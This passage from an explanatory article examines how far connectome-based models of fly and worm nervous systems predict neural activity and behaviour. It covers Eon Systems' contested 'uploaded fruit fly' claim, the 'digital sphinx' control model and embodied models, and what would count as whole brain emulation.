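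The researchers then removed parts of the connectome and let training fill them in. Models given only which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, made poor predictions. Models given the connections between individual cells but not the synapse counts made the right neurons direction-selective but got their preferred directions wrong. Predictions of whether neurons prefer light or dark held up as long as the model had the measured sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory).

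Cell types also mattered. Treating all four subtypes of T4 as one type, and all four of T5 as another, did not make the models worse. But when Lappalainen and colleagues reduced all the cell types to one excitatory, one inhibitory and one mixed type, the models did about as badly as those with random parameters. The model must therefore specify which synapses can have different strengths, as well as how many synapses there are.

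### Three answers for one neuron

The 50 models predicted different responses for some neurons, even with the full connectome and training. Their different predictions for T4c, the subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies, show why.

| Behaviour of T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

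The task error is the average distance between the estimated motion arrows and the true ones. Choosing the group with the lowest task error would have identified the correct one here, but by a very small margin. The group that gets the direction backwards is only 0.4% worse, and the models in which T4c can't detect direction are 1.1% worse.

The difference between the first two groups comes from two inhibitory inputs, Mi4 and Mi9, which reach T4c from opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 prefers light and Mi9 prefers dark. A bright edge moving down reaches the Mi4 side first and triggers inhibition that suppresses T4c. In the backwards models, Mi4 prefers dark and Mi9 prefers light, so the inhibition comes from the other side and T4c prefers downward motion. Both versions use the same synapse counts and signs. They may perform the task almost equally well because the decoder is trained alongside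 the model and can learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of downward motion.

Across all 50 models, those with lower task error tended to have more realistic tuning in T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. A neural recording would identify the realistic models much more reliably than task error does. If an experimenter knows that T4c prefers upward motion and discards the models in which it does not, Mi4 and Mi9 also have the correct preferences in the remaining models.

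### When does wiring settle activity?

The T4c example is one case of a general problem. Many parameter settings fit one wiring diagram. If a model neuron has ten inputs and an experimenter knows its response to four patterns of input activity, each response above zero gives one equation for the ten connection strengths. A response of zero shows only that the inputs added up to zero or below. Four equations can't determine ten unknowns, so at least six combinations of strengths can vary without changing the known responses. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2022) worked out the shape of this space of solutions in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* and checked the theory on about 4,500 networks trained to produce approximately the same activity.

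A neuron with only four inputs would have far less freedom, so sparse wiring should make activity easier to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They used each trained network as a stand-in for a brain, copied its wiring and the signs of its connections into a second network, and trained the copy on the same digits without giving it the original connection strengths. When each network had 10% of its possible connections, the responses of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80% connectivity, it was 0.38.

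When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, each off by up to 50%, the correlation was above 0.9 at every level of connectivity. The fly model falls between the two cases, because synapse counts give it relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not across pairs. The digit experiment is a favourable test in one respect, since each copy learned exactly the task the original had learned. A fly's optic lobe does much more than estimate motion, and nobody has a full list of its tasks.

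A model trained on a harder task may predict neural activity better and still have the wrong strengths for individual synapses. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, including remembering a signal and keeping track of position. More complex tasks made the networks' activity more alike but their connection strengths less alike.

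Recording a few neurons is another way to narrow the choice. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied networks whose wiring is known but whose neurons have unknown properties. They found that the number of neurons an experimenter must record depends on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns that make it up), not on the size of the network. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of only five patterns, a small set of recordings can reveal those patterns, and the connectome helps to work out how they combine in the other neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also found that inferring the activity of unrecorded neurons fails without the connectome.

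This result is encouraging for a circuit with simple activity, but less so for a whole brain engaged in many behaviours, where activity could have many more independent patterns.

### Measuring the signals in a worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* allows a more direct test, because biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and can now activate its neurons one at a time. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this with light in 113 worms while recording activity across the head. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second.

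Neurons with a direct wired connection were more likely to affect each other, as expected. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some pairs with no direct connection showed a strong effect. Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment with a model based on synapse counts and on signs estimated from gene expression. Its predictions of response size were so poor that the best-fitting line did worse than assuming the average response for every pair. Agreement improved when they fitted the connection strengths and signs to the recordings, but remained poor.

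Some of the mismatch comes from signals that don't travel through synapses. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, yet several neurons responded when the researchers activated it. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, three of those cell types responded weakly or not at all. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only by such signals, some in less than a second. Neuropeptides may work especially well in an animal this small because they don't have far to diffuse.

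The atlas is limited because its worms were immobilised and had genetic modifications that made them less active than normal. The anatomical model also relied on assumed timescales and other parameters, which could partly explain its failure.

A later preprint from the same laboratory narrowed the gap considerably. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues fitted a new model to the recordings, in which one neuron could directly influence another only where the connectome has a synapse between them. They tested it on worms left out of the fitting. The model's accuracy in capturing individual neurons' responses was 92% of the responses' own reproducibility, a sensible benchmark because the same stimulation produces different responses in different worms. The model also explained responses between unconnected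 neurons as signals that passed through several others.

As a control, Creamer and colleagues shuffled the connectome, and the models did much worse. Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve them. This is strong evidence that the worm's wiring constrains its activity. But the connection strengths and signs came from the recordings, so the result supports a weaker claim than the one Randi and colleagues tested, that anatomy could predict the responses in advance.

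It also doesn't rule out an important role for neuropeptides. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Creamer said that wireless signals may matter a great deal for particular connections, and that differences between worms could hide some of their effect. Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist not involved in the work, pointed out in the same article that the fitted model doesn't show which pathways cause a response. He suggested testing it on a part of the nervous system biologists already understand, such as the sensory system.

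Wiring and signalling still look different on a larger scale. Another preprint from Leifer's laboratory, also described in The Transmitter, found that groups of closely wired neurons mostly don't match groups that respond together, except in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* found a similar mismatch between the atlas and groups from a simulation of the wiring, although the two data sets covered somewhat different neurons.

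*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how strongly neurons affect one another in the living fly brain. The method combines experiments with statistics to build a causal map called an effectome.

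## Do these models show that a brain can be copied without being understood?

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to build whole brain emulations, released a video of a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating, alongside a display of neural activity. A couple of days later, the company's chief executive announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He listed only four ingredients: the graph of connections, their synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. He argued that because these were enough, the wiring must hold much more information than the neuron model, and that this is good news for full emulation.

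In 2024, Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions from a brain model with no body. The 91% figure matches the share they confirmed, so it doesn't measure how well the animal in the video behaves. Judging the video requires knowing how much of the animal's behaviour came from the connectome.

### What Eon connected to what

Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems published a technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team, which included Philip Shiu, had combined three published models: Shiu's whole-brain model, the motion-vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues, and NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes what the body senses to the brain model, runs the model, and moves the body according to the output.

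The inputs are based on earlier experiments. Contact with sugar activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates the touch sensors of the antennae. For output, the program reads a few neurons with known roles. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets forward speed, the antennal descending neurons start grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding. Someone also had to decide how strongly each event should drive the sensory neurons and how far a given firing rate should turn the body. Eon described these mappings as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand".

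The FlyWire connectome stops at the neck, so no neuron in the brain model moves a leg directly. Instead, the program sends each command to a controller in the body model that can already produce walking or grooming. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

Accounts of the work disagree about whether Eon used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a reward. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company used it to connect the pieces. But Eon wrote in its own post that it had chosen the mappings between brain and body by hand, and described reinforcement learning as an alternative. The body's controllers had been trained to imitate the movements of real flies, but the link between brain and body had not been trained.

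The post made much weaker claims than the announcement. Eon Systems called the visual activity "decorative", because it hardly affected what the fly did. The simulated fly had no hunger, no learning and no escape response, and the program read only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon also wrote that nobody should yet take the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce the fly's full range of behaviour.

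Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded", including Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Hayworth said he had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. In a longer statement, he accused Eon of trying to steal a victory that belongs to whoever eventually does upload a fly.

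Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the video is flawed evidence because a body that can already balance, walk and groom will turn almost any signal into fly-like behavior, including the output of a random generator. The setting helps too, because a fly that meets dust, then a trail, then food may have only one sensible thing to do at each step. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, a co-author of the motion-vision model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

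Eon's post reports no test with a shuffled connectome. Shiu and colleagues had already run one for feeding, in a model without a body, and the sugar signal nearly always failed to reach MN9. That test is evidence that the wiring matters for starting to feed. The video adds nothing to this, and there is no such evidence for walking.

Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the result was not a full copy of a fly and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. "Embodied model" is more accurate, because "twin" suggests a match to a particular fly, which nobody has tested.

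### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a group at the University of Washington posted a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of *C. elegans*, a legless roundworm with 302 neurons, to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to make the legs follow the recorded movements of real flies.

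The resulting model walked realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs, even though a fly's legs alone have more motor neurons than the worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues concluded that the model reveals nothing about either animal, because the worm's neurons no longer have the roles they have in a worm. Correct behaviour from a trained system is therefore not evidence that it contains a working copy of a brain. Eon's method had no trained decoder, so the sphinx doesn't reproduce it, but the sphinx shows why a convincing video is weak evidence that a brain has been copied.

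Brunton and colleagues also argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder. The eLife reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with the warning but pointed out that nobody had tested this. Two of them added that the worm's circuits can produce the rhythms it uses to crawl. The decoder might have turned such a rhythm into steps, in which case the wiring would have contributed something.

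Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the stepping legs, which means the body may have produced much of it. Only the missing control could show whether it did. One reviewer also suspected that the same result would be harder to get with behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight.

The same caution applies to the game-playing demonstrations of September 2026. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported that software engineers had used the new male connectome to play *Doom*, *Mario 64* and *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find, and most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* player, for example, was overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input.

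### An untrained network in a body

The obvious way to avoid the sphinx's problem is to train nothing. In October 2026, Minnick and colleagues connected their untrained BANC model, which uses Shiu's constants, to NeuroMechFly through two fixed rules. One rule turns smells and approaching objects into sensory firing, and the other turns the network's output into movement.

Seven of the 15 pathways they had tested without the body met every criterion. Two were for taste, two for escape, two for steering and one for grooming. Shuffling the wiring also stopped each of these from driving its target. Of the other eight pathways, four failed and four passed only in part. In one of the partial passes, a neuron for walking backwards drove the legs, but the model couldn't show in which direction.

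Every pathway that supplied at least 2% of an identified neuron's input synapses worked at some level of drive, while the seven that supplied 0.03% or less did not.

In the body, the simulated fly had to find 32 odour sources across nine arenas, most of them with walls in the way. Minnick and colleagues ran 20 flies, each with different random input, under several conditions.

| Condition | Share of odour sources reached |
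|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired control | 18% |
| Mushroom body disconnected | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

A further test replayed leg commands recorded from successful runs, with the fly's senses cut off and its starting direction turned 30 degrees from the original heading. The fly reached 2% of the sources in these replays, compared with 94% when it started at the same angle with its senses intact.

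These results are much better evidence than the Eon video, because the same body and the same rules failed with the wrong wiring. But much of the behaviour came from the rules. A formula compares the smell on the two sides of the head and shortens the steps on the stronger side, which turns the fly towards the source. The network contributes a single number, v, which sets how strongly the fly turns. To get v, the model subtracts the firing of the mushroom-body output neurons that promote avoidance from the firing of those that promote approach, and scales the result. Minnick and colleagues knew which neurons promote approach and which promote avoidance from earlier experiments on living flies.

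When no wall is near, the step size on the side with the stronger smell is:

step size = 1 − 0.8 × e × v, kept between 0.3 and 1

Here e measures the difference in smell between the two sides, and a difference of half a percent already brings it to about 1. With the measured wiring, v was 1.41, so the formula gives a value below the limit and the legs take steps of 0.3, producing a sharp turn. With the rewired control, v was 0.11, so the formula gives 0.91 and there is hardly any turn.

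In an arena with three sources, flies with a disconnected mushroom body reached none. When Minnick and colleagues fixed v at 0.7, those flies all reached all three, so in this task a constant can replace the 4,608 disconnected neurons. The gap between 95% and 18% shows that the measured wiring carries enough activity from the nose to the right output neurons to keep v high, and that shuffled wiring doesn't. This is a real finding about several layers of connections, but the network did not compute where to go. The replay result has a similar limit, since cutting off the senses also disables the hand-written steering.

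The activity of the simulated neurons also depends little on what the fly smells. In the unmodified network, any odour activated 68% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, and the cells kept firing after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues brought most odours close to the real range by cutting the output of one class of neurons in the first smell centre to 15% of its original strength. Part of the problem was an error in neurotransmitter prediction, which made the model's two APL cells excite the Kenyon cells instead of inhibiting them as they do in real flies. Correcting this error alone lowered the share of active Kenyon cells to 42%.

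The steering neurons had a different problem. DNa02 passed its test because it increased the drive to the legs on its own side, but in the simulated body a stronger drive means longer steps, which turn the fly away from that side. A real fly turns towards the side where DNa02 is active. When the rest of the network was silent, activating the left DNa02 spun the simulated fly 269 degrees to the right. With moderate input from the smell receptors, the right DNa02 turned the fly the correct way, and so did its neighbour DNa01 on both sides. As in the simulations without a body, some neurons act by reducing activity that a silent network doesn't have.

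Learning also depended partly on the researchers' choices. Minnick and colleagues let a punishment signal weaken the connections from Kenyon cells to certain output neurons while the simulated fly was smelling an odour. Afterwards v fell to −0.33 and all 20 flies avoided the source. But the signal had almost the same effect without the odour, because the Kenyon cells were firing anyway. The flies learned to avoid the odour specifically only in the version with the reduced connections. The researchers also had to choose which connections the signal could reach. When it reached all of them, the trained flies neither approached nor avoided the odour.

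### How much understanding went in?

Supporters of emulation can make their case without the Eon video. Before 2024, it was quite possible that identical model neurons connected according to a raw wiring map would produce silence or noise, as one would expect if ion channels and neuromodulators shaped every computation. Instead, the crude model predicted the effects of taste neurons that biologists had misjudged, and a constant tuned on one fly still worked, though more weakly, in another. Shuffling the connections destroyed these results. Andregg seems right that, for those circuits at least, the wiring carries a large part of what is needed.

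Critics reply that the successes come from a favourable sample. Feeding, grooming and escape involve few steps from sense organ to muscle, work in much the same way in every fly, and had been studied by biologists for years. The model does best where one pathway supplies a large share of its target's input. It does badly where a circuit depends on ongoing activity or fine control of inhibition, as in smell. These results give little reason for optimism about memory, which differs from one animal to the next. Mindplex reports that Andregg has called neuron modelling "the biggest uncertainty" in emulating a human brain, which is in tension with his claim that the fly shows how little the neuron model matters.

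The best answer to the charge of selection is that researchers can only test a model against known results, so they have to start with well-studied circuits. The failures are also informative, because Minnick and colleagues traced several of them to particular omissions. They propose adding each omitted feature back separately and scoring the model against the same measurements. If a few additions fixed most of the failures, the case for emulation would be stronger.

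The other dispute is about how much understanding the models required. Researchers had to know which neurons taste sugar, which ones steer, and which outputs of the mushroom body mean "approach". A supporter can answer that most of these facts are labels for the brain's inputs and outputs, and that a scan of the whole body would supply them by tracing each nerve to its sense organ or muscle. Andregg says Eon plans to scan both brain and body for this reason. Shiu's model identified the cells between the antennae and the grooming command without those cells being labeled in advance.

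That answer works for taste neurons and muscles but not for the mushroom body, whose output neurons lie deep in the brain. It also doesn't cover the repairs. Minnick and colleagues knew that 68% was wrong only because others had recorded Kenyon cells in living flies, so the same fault could go unnoticed in a brain nobody had studied.

Supporters of emulation without understanding can reply that *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) never promised emulation from wiring alone. Researchers can measure how many cells respond to a smell and adjust a model to match, without any theory of what the cells are for. This is a good reply, and emulation without understanding remains possible. But supporters who make it have to give up the idea that a wiring diagram is nearly enough, because the builders would also need recordings from all over the brain.

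Such recordings will be hard to get from larger brains. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, expect connectomes to exceed recordings in scale for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules. They propose learning to do this in small animals first. A 2026 feature from the McGovern Institute at MIT takes the more sceptical view that emulating a human brain would require understanding what its circuits do as well as mapping them.

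### What would count as a successful emulation?

The quarrel over Eon's fly arose partly because the field has no agreed standard. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, distinguish simulation from emulation using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none, because it would reproduce the causes of the writer's behaviour.

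Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales, including how accurate the connections are, what share of the neurons is present, how detailed each neuron is, and whether the model includes plasticity and neuromodulation. A model must contain at least 90% of the neurons to count as "whole brain". Eon's fly scores well on connections and neuron numbers, but it uses simple point neurons and ranks lowest on plasticity and neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues assess faithfulness separately, so even a model with all the required parts would have to match measurements from the animal.

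The Carboncopies Foundation emphasizes that match. It proposes testing whether the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as a living fly's, both during a task and when the fly is idle. For example, the foundation asks whether the model has the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons that tracks which way the animal is facing, and whether its responses change with its internal state. An upload would also have to carry the memories or synaptic strengths of one individual. By these criteria, reaching the food matters little. The sphinx would fail at once, and Minnick and colleagues' network would fail because of its Kenyon cells.
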